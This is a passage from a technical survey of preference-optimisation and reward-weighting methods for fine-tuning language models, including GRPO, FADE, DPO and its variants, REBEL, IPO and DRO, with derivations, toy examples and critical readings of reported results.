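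A similar calculation casts doubt on the importance of balance as such. Since success and failure probabilities sum to one, p∇̄_S averages to ∇p over fresh responses and q∇̄_F to −∇p. The expected update is therefore

(w_S + w_F) ∇p

The two weights affect a prompt's step only through their sum, which changes the step's length but not its direction. For example, doubling the weight on failures turns Dr. GRPO's ∇p into (1 + p)∇p. Any other effect of imbalance between the weights has to come from noise in small groups, slightly outdated responses or ratio clipping. All three were present in these experiments, which ran generation and training asynchronously.

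Decugis and colleagues' observations are more reliable than their formula. In their runs, entropy closely followed the ratio of positive to negative weighting, and runs that gave more weight to successes lost entropy fastest. Runs that gave more weight to failures kept their entropy and improved quickly at first, but then their rewards declined.

Decugis and colleagues trace this decline to how training changed the model's weights. They measured how much of the change in the output layer lay along its leading direction (100% would mean a rank-one change). At 7 billion parameters, this was 78% to 96% for the unbalanced methods and about 61% for the balanced ones. The shared direction mostly lowered the probability of tokens that don't belong in code, such as Chinese, Russian and Thai text. Their explanation is that wrong answers have little in common beyond such tokens, so the rest of their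 gradients cancel out. When they periodically reset the last four layers towards their original values, the run that favoured failures lost most of its gains, while GRPO benefited. At 32 billion parameters, the leading direction accounted for 46% of the change under a mildly unbalanced method and 2% under GRPO.

### The FADE schedule and its results

FADE changes the weighting during training. A response with reward r_i in a group with mean r̄ gets the weight

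(1 − r̄)^(α−1) (r_i − r̄), divided by δ if r_i is below r̄

The exponent α is 3 when the average success rate is low and falls to 1 once that rate reaches 60%, so training moves from hard prompts to medium ones. The divisor δ starts at 1 and can fall to 0.3 as entropy drops below a target, which increases the weight on failures late in training.

The experiments used Code World Model 32B and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B already fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Both models were trained on programming problems from a pool of 25,000. Learning rates were adjusted so that no formula gained an advantage just from having larger weights. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 recent programming problems. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@100 is the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts.

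| Method | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@100 | 32B pass@1 | 32B pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| REINFORCE | 29.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Failures doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Power weighting, α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

At 7B, most of the gain over GRPO comes from focusing on hard prompts, which power weighting does without a schedule. At 32B, FADE's lead of 1.1 points in pass@1 is smaller than the reported standard deviations. FADE reached its best pass@1 earlier than power weighting did, by 20,000 steps at 7B and 2,000 steps at 32B. GRPO levelled off sooner than either, but at a lower pass@1 than FADE's at both sizes.

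On AIME, a mathematics competition that the models hadn't trained for, a fixed variant of power weighting beat both FADE and GRPO at 32B. The variant, which uses different formulas for successes and failures, scored 70.3% on the 2024 problems, against 64.6% for FADE and 58.4% for GRPO. At 7B, doubling the weight on failures gave 43.1% against GRPO's 37.9%, although Decugis and colleagues say that such weighting harms generalisation. Its pass@100 was slightly lower than GRPO's, as they would expect, but the difference was within the margin of error.

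Rank-one updates may not be harmful in themselves. In the 7B run with the entropy target that did best on LiveCodeBench, the leading direction accounted for 88% of the output layer's change after 40,000 steps. A higher target gave 91% and the best pass@1 of any 7B run on AIME 2025. The study's version of asymmetric REINFORCE scored 38.1% on LiveCodeBench, but its formula raises the baseline by 0.01 instead of lowering it, so it doesn't test the method that Arnal and colleagues proposed.

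### From right-or-wrong rewards to scores

All of these results come from binary rewards that a program can verify. Reward-model scores can also be divided into positive and negative mass. For these scores, m_S is the average of the positive weights, counting the others as zero, and m_F is the average magnitude of the negative weights, again counting the others as zero. Subtracting the mean makes m_S and m_F equal, at 0.5 each in the running example.

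The dependence on difficulty doesn't carry over to reward-model scores. With centred scores, each mass is half the average distance from the mean. For right-or-wrong rewards that is pq, which depends on how often the model succeeds. For reward-model scores it measures only their spread. GRPO also divides by σ, which makes each mass about 0.4 on every prompt if the scores are roughly normal. FADE's factor (1 − r̄)^(α−1) is meaningless for a group whose mean score is 3.5. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests replacing the success rate with the mean reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but leaves non-binary rewards to further study. Squashing reward-model scores into that range wouldn't be enough, because their level isn't comparable across prompts.

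Scaling the negative weights also affects continuous scores more than binary rewards, where it changes only the size of each prompt's training step. For example, doubling the negative weights changes the weights of responses A, B, C and D from 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 to 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −3. The gap between C and D is now twice the gap between A and B, so training pushes the model away from the worst responses more strongly than toward the best. This changes the training objective, which may be what a developer wants.

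A negative weight is also weaker evidence that a response is bad when it comes from reward-model scores. If answers are simply marked correct or incorrect, centring never gives a correct answer a negative weight. With reward-model scores, a good response gets one whenever it scores below its group's average. In a group scoring 5, 4, 3 and 2, the last response gets −1.5 even if people would be happy with it. Nobody has tested whether the finding that successes resemble one another more than failures do also applies to open-ended writing, where good answers can differ widely.

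### Whether to use negative weights at all

Du and colleagues built VAR around positive weights because a weighted SFT loss with negative weights has no lower bound. This holds for a plain weighted loss on a fixed dataset, but either tapering or putting the reference penalty inside the weight restores the bound, so the problem doesn't rule out learning from low-scoring responses in general.

Positive weights have a second advantage when the scores are unreliable. If the reward model wrongly gives D a low score, RWR at β = 1 lowers D's probability from 0.25 to 0.03 and no further, whereas signed weights on stored data keep lowering it. The disadvantage of positive weights is that they lose information, especially on hard prompts, where nearly all responses are bad and little is left to learn from. Le Roux and colleagues provide the best evidence of this loss, but it comes from mathematics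 problems, where wrong answers can be identified reliably.

Positive weights are the safer choice for responses that other models wrote and a reward model scored. Centred signed weights suit responses that the policy has just generated, because failures drop out of the data as they become rare. Reusing stored failures is reasonable with a taper, but this requires the log-probability of each response under the model that wrote it. If those log-probabilities are unavailable, the penalised weights derived by Cao and colleagues are an alternative, because they need only the current policy and the reference.

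## Turning scores into preference pairs

A pairwise loss also lowers the probability of low-scoring responses, but this effect weakens as the model favors the higher-scoring response in a pair more strongly. The loss needs probabilities only from the current policy and the reference model, so a developer can train on stored responses without knowing how likely they were under the model that wrote them. DPO, the best-known pairwise loss, uses only the order of the two scores, and much of the later work on it tries to use their size too.

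### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO puts β times each response's log-likelihood ratio in place of its score in the Bradley-Terry model, where Z(x) cancels. The predicted preference for the winner is therefore σ(βm), where m is the pairwise margin:

m = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed winner, −log σ(βm). Since the derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), its gradient is

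∇_θ L = −β σ(−βm) [∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A training step therefore raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, and the same factor σ(−βm) scales both updates. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair gets a factor of 0.5. A over D, with a score gap of 3, gets the same factor as A over B, with a gap of 1, and as two near-tied responses that score 0.02 and 0.01.

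At β = 1, the factor falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 1, to 0.05 at 3 and to 0.007 at 5. A linear loss of −0.5m has the same first step as DPO, but its gradient with respect to the margin stays constant, and the loss can fall without limit. Suppose each response has its own adjustable logit, and measure training time as the learning rate times the number of steps. The linear loss brings the margin to 5 at time 5 and to 10 at time 10, while DPO reaches the same margins at time 76 and about 11,000. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the factor in practice could make the language model degenerate.

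The factor has a drawback when labels are wrong. For example, when the policy already favours the response labelled as the loser and βm = −2, the factor is 0.88, compared with 0.12 at βm = 2. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO therefore makes its largest updates on pairs whose labels contradict the policy, and so overfits mislabelled pairs.

### Building pairs from scores

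Four scored responses form six possible pairs. The table compares common ways of choosing among these pairs by their effect on the first update at β = 1. The last column gives the total weight on each response's log-probability.

| Construction | Pairs | First push on A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A–D | +0.50, 0, 0, −0.50 |
| Best against a random other | A–B, A–C or A–D | +0.50, −0.17, −0.17, −0.17 on average |
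| All pairs | all six | +1.50, +0.50, −0.50, −1.50 |
| Minimum gap of 2 | A–C, A–D, B–D | +1.00, +0.50, −0.50, −1.00 |
| All pairs, Bradley-Terry labels | all six | +1.06, +0.38, −0.38, −1.06 on average |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the most reliable label, but it ignores the responses in between, B and C. It also tends to select reward-model errors, because the highest of many scores is the most likely to be an overestimate. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs the best response with a random one, which gives the policy no information about the order of B, C and D.

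When all pairs are used, each response's push is its wins minus its losses, divided by two. The pushes therefore depend only on rank, and would be the same if A scored 20. They match the centred scores exactly here only because the four scores are evenly spaced. The number of pairs also grows quickly with group size, from six for four responses to 28 for eight. Unless the code averages over each prompt's pairs, prompts with larger groups or fewer ties count for more.

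Requiring a minimum score gap between the two responses removes pairs whose labels are little better than coin flips. It also drops prompts whose responses all score about the same. The right threshold depends on the reward model's scale. A pair with a large gap can still have a poor winner. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) describes using the reward model to select pairs with a high-quality winner when no correct answer is available. Selecting pairs this way treats scores as comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure.

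The last construction in the table draws each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability. A beats D 95% of the time and beats B 73% of the time, so some labels go against the scores. The reason for adding this noise is that no other construction in the table has a loss with its minimum at π*.

### Why hard labels miss the target

If the higher-scoring response wins with probability p, the expected loss for the pair is

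−p log σ(βm) − (1 − p) log σ(−βm)

Its minimum is at σ(βm) = p, or βm = log(p/(1 − p)), which is exactly the score gap when p comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the same condition without any scores:

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With equal reference probabilities, A should end up 2.7 times as likely as B at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. If A always wins, p = 1 and the ratio is infinite for every β. A smaller β still gives larger margins late in training, because σ(−βm) approaches zero more slowly, but the learning rate and the number of steps now determine the final margin.

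Human labels partly avoid this problem. Annotators disagree, so similar pairs often carry opposite labels, and a policy that generalises across them settles at a finite margin. A reward model labels the same pair the same way every time. Drawing one random label per pair and reusing it over many epochs doesn't help much, because a policy that can memorise the pairs fits it as a hard label, even when it is wrong. The training code has to redraw the labels each epoch or put p directly into the loss.

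Hard labels are most harmful when the losing response is also good. The target gives B a probability of 0.24, almost the same as its reference probability, but training only on the pair A over B pushes B's probability towards zero. The *Nemotron-4* report cites this "unlearning" of high-quality losing responses as its reason for replacing DPO.

### Putting the score gap back into the loss

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the scaled margin βm. Their loss, ODPO, is −log σ(βm − Δ), where Δ increases with the score gap. They justify it by adding independent Gumbel-distributed noise to each response's estimated reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref). The winner's noisy reward then exceeds the loser's by more than Δ with probability σ(βm − Δ).

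If Δ equals the score gap, the factor at the start is 0.95 for A over D and 0.73 for A over B. In most of their experiments, however, Amini and colleagues set Δ to the logarithm of the gap g, which makes the loss log(1 + g exp(−βm)) and the factor at the start g/(1 + g). A gap of 3 gives 0.75, and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.01. The logarithm is negative for gaps below 1, so the main effect may be to give near-ties little weight rather than to require larger margins for clear winners.

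Using p itself as a soft label in the expected loss above gives conservative DPO (cDPO). Its factor is p − σ(βm), which is zero when σ(βm) = p and negative at larger margins. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes GDPO, which multiplies the margin inside the sigmoid by 2p − 1. The table compares the factors at β = 1.

| Loss | Gap 3 | Gap 1 | Gap 0.01 | Margin at which the push stops |
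|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| ODPO, Δ = gap | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | none |
| ODPO, Δ = log gap | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.01 | none |
| Soft labels (cDPO) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.002 | the score gap |
| GDPO | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.002 | none |

GDPO and cDPO make the same first step, but GDPO keeps going after cDPO stops. The GDPO paper describes cDPO's stopping as a weakness and illustrates it with a synthetic problem of 100 actions, in which the training data have two peaks and the true reward rises linearly. The cDPO policy fitted the preference data accurately but put its highest probability on low-reward actions, while DPO and GDPO moved probability to high-reward ones. We would expect this of π* when the reference strongly favours a poor response. If the result is unwelcome, a smaller β is a better remedy than a loss that overshoots the target, because it changes the target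 explicitly.

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), first used for Nemotron-4, trains the policy so that its scaled margin matches the score gap. The *Nemotron-4* report measures the mismatch by the KL divergence between the two win probabilities, σ(r_w − r_l) and σ(βm). Up to a constant, this is the soft-label loss with p computed from each pair's scores. Sun and colleagues classify other methods in the same framework, where DPO has an infinite target gap for every pair and cDPO with a fixed p has the same finite gap for every pair. Replacing the KL divergence with a squared difference gives the regression losses, such as REBEL.

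Sun and colleagues also extend RPO to a whole group by comparing two softmax distributions, one computed from the scores and the other from β log(π_θ/π_ref). On the running example, the first weights are +0.39, −0.01, −0.16 and −0.22. These match the first logit changes under weighted SFT, but here they multiply the log-probabilities directly, so C and D have negative weights of their own. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) criticizes the Nemotron-4 version because it came without a theoretical justification and cannot run online, meaning on responses the policy has just generated. Sun and colleagues' framework has a theoretical justification and can run online.

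Experiments support using the gap, but they are dated. Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 14 values of β and two random seeds for each method. They counted the runs on the Pareto front, which are those that no other run beat on both sentiment and closeness to the reference. ODPO produced all of the runs on the front when training used 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them when it used 7,500. In a second test, on toxic prompts, ODPO cut the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up. An ablation on film reviews fits the idea that near-ties matter most. The average reward reached about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 with the logarithmic offset, but only at a divergence of about 1 with the plain gap.

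For summarisation, the offset came from human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. At five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each comparison used 100 prompts, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from 50%.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Another way to use the gaps is to train on the prompts where they are large. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to each prompt, compute the Bradley-Terry probability for every pair and take the variance of these probabilities. Each pair counts in both orders, so the mean is always 0.5 and the preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)². It is at most 0.25, and is 0.11 for the running example and 0.00002 for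 the near-tied prompt.

In their theory, the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most proportional to the cube root of its preference variance, computed from the policy's own log-likelihood ratios. As stated, this bound fails at the first training step, when the policy still equals the reference. Every predicted preference is then 0.5, so the variance is zero, but the factor that scales a labelled pair's gradient is 0.5, so the gradient is generally not zero. The bound makes sense if the order within each pair is random, but in training pairs the order is set by which response won. A second theorem replaces the policy's preferences with the reward model's and adds an error term. In the running example, that term starts at 3 or more even with centred scores, much larger than the variance, which cannot exceed 0.25.

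Preference variance suits soft labels better, because it is the average square of their first factor, p − 0.5. With hard labels, high-variance prompts more plausibly help because their pairs are likely to be labeled correctly.

In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance. They paired each prompt's best response with its worst. The table gives win rates in percent, with AlpacaEval corrected for length.

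| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0: highest, random, lowest | Arena-Hard: highest, random, lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2, 34.9, 34.8 | 32.2, 31.0, 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2, 33.6, 32.9 | 30.0, 28.8, 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2, 31.0, 30.1 | 19.6, 17.7, 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5, 29.1, 28.2 | 20.4, 18.0, 16.7 |

The high-variance half beat the random half in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. It also beat the half with the largest score gaps, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on AlpacaEval, across two further datasets and three sizes of reward model. One likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry probability levels off as the score gap grows. A prompt with scores of 20, 0, 0 and 0 has a very large gap, perhaps because of a single reward-model error, but its preference variance is only 0.125. After correction for length,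 the advantage over gap selection is largest with the middle-sized reward model, although Guo and colleagues write that it widens with the weakest one.

The most striking result comes from the preference labels supplied with UltraFeedback. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave 34.3% on AlpacaEval and 30.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 32.5% and 28.8% for the full dataset. The paper calls these labels human annotations, but GPT-4 provided UltraFeedback's ratings. The comparison also lacks a run on a random 10% of prompts. Both runs lasted two epochs, so the full-data run made ten times as many updates with hard labels, and some of the smaller run's advantage could come from stopping earlier.

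### DPO as ratio estimation

Kim and colleagues interpret DPO as estimating a ratio. For each pair, the data ratio R_data = (1 − p)/p is the odds that the loser would have won, and the policy's ratio is R = exp(−βm). The data ratio is 0.05 for A over D and 0.37 for A over B, while the policy's ratio starts at 1 for both. DPO fits the policy's ratio to the data ratio by logistic regression, one of several established ways to estimate a ratio.

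Their generalisation, Bregman Preference Optimization, measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, the distance between a convex function h and its tangent line. The data ratio is unknown for any single pair, but it drops out of the loss up to a constant:

E[h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R)]

Kim and colleagues prove that every strictly convex h gives the same optimum as DPO if the model can represent it. On a single pair, the direction of the gradient is the same too, and only its size depends on h. Their preferred choice, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), replaces DPO's factor σ(−βm) with

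(R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ))/4

This equals 0.5 at the start, as in DPO. As the margin grows, it fades with λ = −0.5 but rises with λ = 0.5, reaching 1.12 at βm = 3. For positive λ, the loss on a hard-labelled pair has no lower bound, and its push grows exponentially, whereas the push of a linear loss stays constant. If labels sometimes flip, the loss has a minimum again, because the flipped pairs push back even harder. The guarantee of a shared optimum therefore gives little protection with reward-model labels, and a developer who chooses a positive λ has to rely on early stopping.

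SBA nevertheless did well in short training runs. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Pythia-2.8B dialogue model trained with SBA to the dataset's preferred answers 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO. The SBA model's answers were also more varied. Three other choices of h scored between 48.5% and 51.0%. The win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 comparisons and a standard error of 3.5 points. Raising λ improved quality and variety up to a point, and it also spread the margins further apart.

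On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Kim and colleagues applied SBA to SimPO, a DPO variant that uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference model. This raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7% to 55.9%. DPO's 48.2% in the same table is not a fair baseline for the change of divergence, because SimPO differs from DPO in other ways too. On Mistral-7B, changing only the divergence in DPO raised the win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%.

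### When the preferred response loses probability too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. This cannot happen when training on a single pair if every response has its own logit, because raising the preferred response's logit and lowering the other's by the same amount always makes the preferred response more likely. It can happen in a language model because its responses share parameters.

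A toy model answers "Yes", "No" or "Never" and has one adjustable number, which measures negativity. Raising this number by 1 changes the three logits by −1, +1 and +2, respectively. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" must lower the number, because that is the only way to raise the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never".

| Margin | Yes | No (preferred) | Never | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
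| 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The loss falls steadily while the opposite of the preferred answer becomes the most likely output. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models trained on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the rejected answer was "No", but harmless variants such as "yes" gained the probability. Whether a large fall in the preferred response's probability is a failure therefore depends on which responses become more likely.

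Their analysis traces displacement to similarity between the two responses in the model's internal representation. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

and a higher score predicts a larger fall. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The order of the scores matched the order of the falls exactly, while the number of edits separating the two texts predicted almost nothing.

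Other researchers blame the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. If the preferred responses follow the reference distribution, their average log-likelihood ratio is −KL(π_ref || π_θ), which cannot be positive. *From r to Q* (2024) uses this to explain why preferred responses lose probability during DPO if the model was first fine-tuned on them. In the running example, even the exact target lowers the average log-probability of reference samples by 0.55. But the argument doesn't apply to winners selected from a group, since A gains 0.95 under the same target. Supervised fine-tuning also can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues observed displacement in models that had skipped it.

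It is harder to predict where the probability goes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example where a policy with limited flexibility wrongly extrapolates high rewards to responses outside the data. The 2026 work on trustworthy systems cites a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability to the response that was already most likely under the model. Lowering one token's probability raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

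Displacement made models much less likely to refuse unsafe prompts in an experiment by Razin and colleagues. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model being trained and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant responses, also reduced refusals. A developer who turns reward-model scores into hard labels creates the same kind of pair whenever two responses differ only slightly.

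Matching the margin to the score gap limits the damage because the margin stops growing sooner. If "No" scored only 0.5 above "Never", training the toy model with soft labels would stop with "No" at 0.78 and "Yes" at 0.13. The loss would then be at its minimum, even though the probability of "Yes" would still have more than doubled.

Adding an SFT term for the preferred response acts directly on that response's absolute probability. In the toy model, when the SFT term has the same weight as the DPO loss, training ends with "No" at a probability of 0.74 and "Yes" at 0.20. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in the refusal rate, but filtering out pairs with similar responses raised the rate further. The filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more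 were kept, so most of the pairs that these models generated for themselves were unsuitable for plain DPO. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models avoided displacement without either remedy.

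## Fitting likelihood ratios directly to scores

Matching the policy to the scores doesn't require preference labels. The formula for the target distribution rearranges to

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

With π_θ in place of π*, the training code can compute the right-hand side and fit it to the left-hand side by minimising the squared difference. This gives every response a finite target, so a low score can't push a response's probability down forever. β log Z(x) is hard to compute, but a developer can either cancel it by comparing two responses or try to estimate it.

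### Fitting the score gap between two responses

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, take the comparison route. Their loss is

[β m − (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))]²

where m is the pairwise margin. A scores 3 above D, so the target margin is 3 nats (units of natural logarithm) at β = 1 and 30 nats at β = 0.1. If the reference gives both the same probability, a margin of 30 makes A e^30 ≈ 10^13 times as likely as D. This is less extreme than it sounds. If both responses have 150 tokens, raising the probability of each token in A by about 10% and lowering each token in D by about 10% is enough.

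The first push on a pair is proportional to its score gap, so A over D gets three times the push of A over B, and a pair with a gap of 0.01 gets almost none. Summed over all six pairs, the push on each response is proportional to its centred score, so the first step is the policy gradient with the mean score as the baseline. Later steps differ because the push shrinks as the margin approaches its target. Making the push proportional to the gap also makes the method sensitive to outliers. If a reward-model error gives A a score of 20, the push on the pair A and D grows sevenfold and its target margin at β = 0.1 becomes 210 nats, while DPO's push would stay the same.

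REBEL as published runs in rounds. Each round draws one response from the current policy and the other from either the current policy or a stored dataset, and it measures the margin relative to the policy at the start of the round. The policy therefore keeps getting sharper, as in repeated rounds of RWR, and nothing keeps it close to the original model over many rounds. Gao and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient, an older algorithm that limits how far each step changes the policy's probabilities, amounts to one approximate step on this regression. REBEL doesn't need to invert a huge matrix, as that algorithm does, or train a value network, as PPO does.

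In 2024 experiments, REBEL beat PPO, DPO and two versions of REINFORCE at summarisation with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with REBEL reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also uses a squared loss, but with the same target for every pair. In the form given by Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, the loss is (βm − 1)², so the winner's margin should be 1/β whatever the scores. If labels are random with Bradley-Terry probability p, the expected loss is smallest at βm = 2p − 1, which brings part of the score information back. These are the target margins at β = 0.1:

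| Pair | Score gap | REBEL | IPO, higher score always wins | IPO, Bradley-Terry labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 3 | 30 | 10 | 9.1 |
| A over B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Near-tie | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |

IPO's fixed target keeps the log-ratio gap between two responses from growing without limit, as it does in DPO with hard labels. With labels from a reward model, however, IPO sets the same 10-nat target for a near-tie as for A over D. REBEL is the better choice when the scores are available and the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful, while IPO is useful when only labels exist.

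Like DPO, neither loss fixes the absolute probability of a response. That requires a value for β log Z.

### Learning the missing constant

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues propose, trains a second network V(x) to supply the constant. It needs only one scored response per prompt, such as an answer that a user rated with a thumbs-up. The loss averages

½ [r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

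over responses from a sampling policy μ, and training adjusts π_θ and V together. Richemond and colleagues prove that the only perfect solution is π* with V = β log Z, provided that μ can produce every response the reference can. The proof is short. Zero loss means that π_θ equals π_ref exp((r − V)/β) for every response, and these probabilities sum to one only if V has the right value.

In the running example at β = 1, the best V starts at the mean score, 0.5, and rises to 1.05 as the policy approaches π*. Like any baseline on stored responses, V affects the direction of training. Errors in V also have a larger effect when β is small. At β = 0.1, setting V 0.1 too low raises the target log-ratio of every response by 1, so training aims to make each one 2.7 times as likely as it should be.

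The proof's condition on coverage matters a great deal. If the data contain only A and B, every V from 0.93 upwards allows a perfect fit. DRO then has the same ambiguity as a pairwise loss, and the connection is exact. Write d_i for r_i − β log(π_θ/π_ref) on response i. With G responses to a prompt, the best V is the average of the d_i, and substituting it gives

(1/G) Σ_i (d_i − d̄)² = (1/G²) Σ_{i<j} (d_i − d_j)²

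The right-hand side is the REBEL loss over all pairs, so DRO adds nothing to REBEL when V fits each prompt exactly. If each prompt has only one response, an exact fit lets V equal the score from the start, so the loss is zero and the policy learns nothing. DRO can work on such data only because V can't memorise each prompt and has to generalise from similar ones.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. DRO clearly outperformed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), another method for single rated responses, which treats Z as constant across the prompts in a batch. They also found that dividing the policy's update by β worked better, probably because the loss is much less sensitive to the policy than to V when β is small. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024)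 objects that DRO treats a whole response as one action, so if a reward model grades each step of a solution, DRO has to merge the grades and can't use the information about which step earned which grade.

### Estimating the constant from samples

Sampling looks simpler than training a second network, but it fails for small β. The estimate of 10^40 samples by Matrenok and colleagues comes from a formula for the typical error in log Z. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the error with n samples is

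√[(exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n]

For σ = 1 and β = 0.1 the exponential is e^100, so n has to be of that order before the error falls to 1. (That is closer to 10^43 than to 10^40, but nobody can draw either number.)

The formula holds only for very large n. With a realistic number of samples, the estimate of β log Z is less noisy than the formula implies but far too low. The true value is σ²/(2β) = 5. With ten samples, the highest score averages 1.54 and the estimate is about 1.3. A million samples would raise it only to about 3.5. The ten-sample estimate is 3.7 too low, which raises every target log-ratio for the prompt by 37, so the loss would train the policy to make every training response vastly more likely, including the bad ones.

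The number of samples needed to estimate log Z depends on the ratio σ/β, as effective sample size does. At a ratio of 2, estimating log Z with an error of 0.1 takes about 5,400 samples. A β of 0.1 is therefore impractical if the scores have a standard deviation of 1, which gives a ratio of 10, but works well if their standard deviation is 0.05, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, replace DRO's network with an estimate from the stored responses to the same prompt:

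Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

This is correct if the stored responses are the only possible ones. Otherwise, it has the same flaw as the formula in the first version of VAR. Substituting Ẑ into the regression gives each stored response the target probability

π_ref(y_i|x) exp(r(x,y_i)/β) / Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

and these targets sum to one over the stored responses. If a prompt has a single stored response, its target probability is 1 however low its score. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half would have to gain 139 nats, while a one-point difference in score changes the target by 1 nat at β = 1. The loss therefore mostly trains the policy to imitate all the stored responses, with a small adjustment for their scores.

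Faye and colleagues tested the method on Flan-T5 models with 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters, also trained on UltraFeedback. They used two language models as judges. Mistral preferred the method's answers to DRO's 83% to 85% of the time, and Llama did so 65% to 75% of the time. The judges disagreed most about the comparison with KTO on the largest model, where the method's win rates were 94% and 61%. All the methods ran with β = 1, so the baselines had little tuning. When Faye and colleagues removed Ẑ and used the raw score as the target, the full method won more than 90% of comparisons with this version. They take this as proof that normalisation matters. The same result would occur if the benefit came from imitation, since removing Ẑ also removes the large upward shift. A comparison with plain SFT on the same stored responses at a matched learning rate would help distinguish these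 explanations.

### Replacing scores with quantiles

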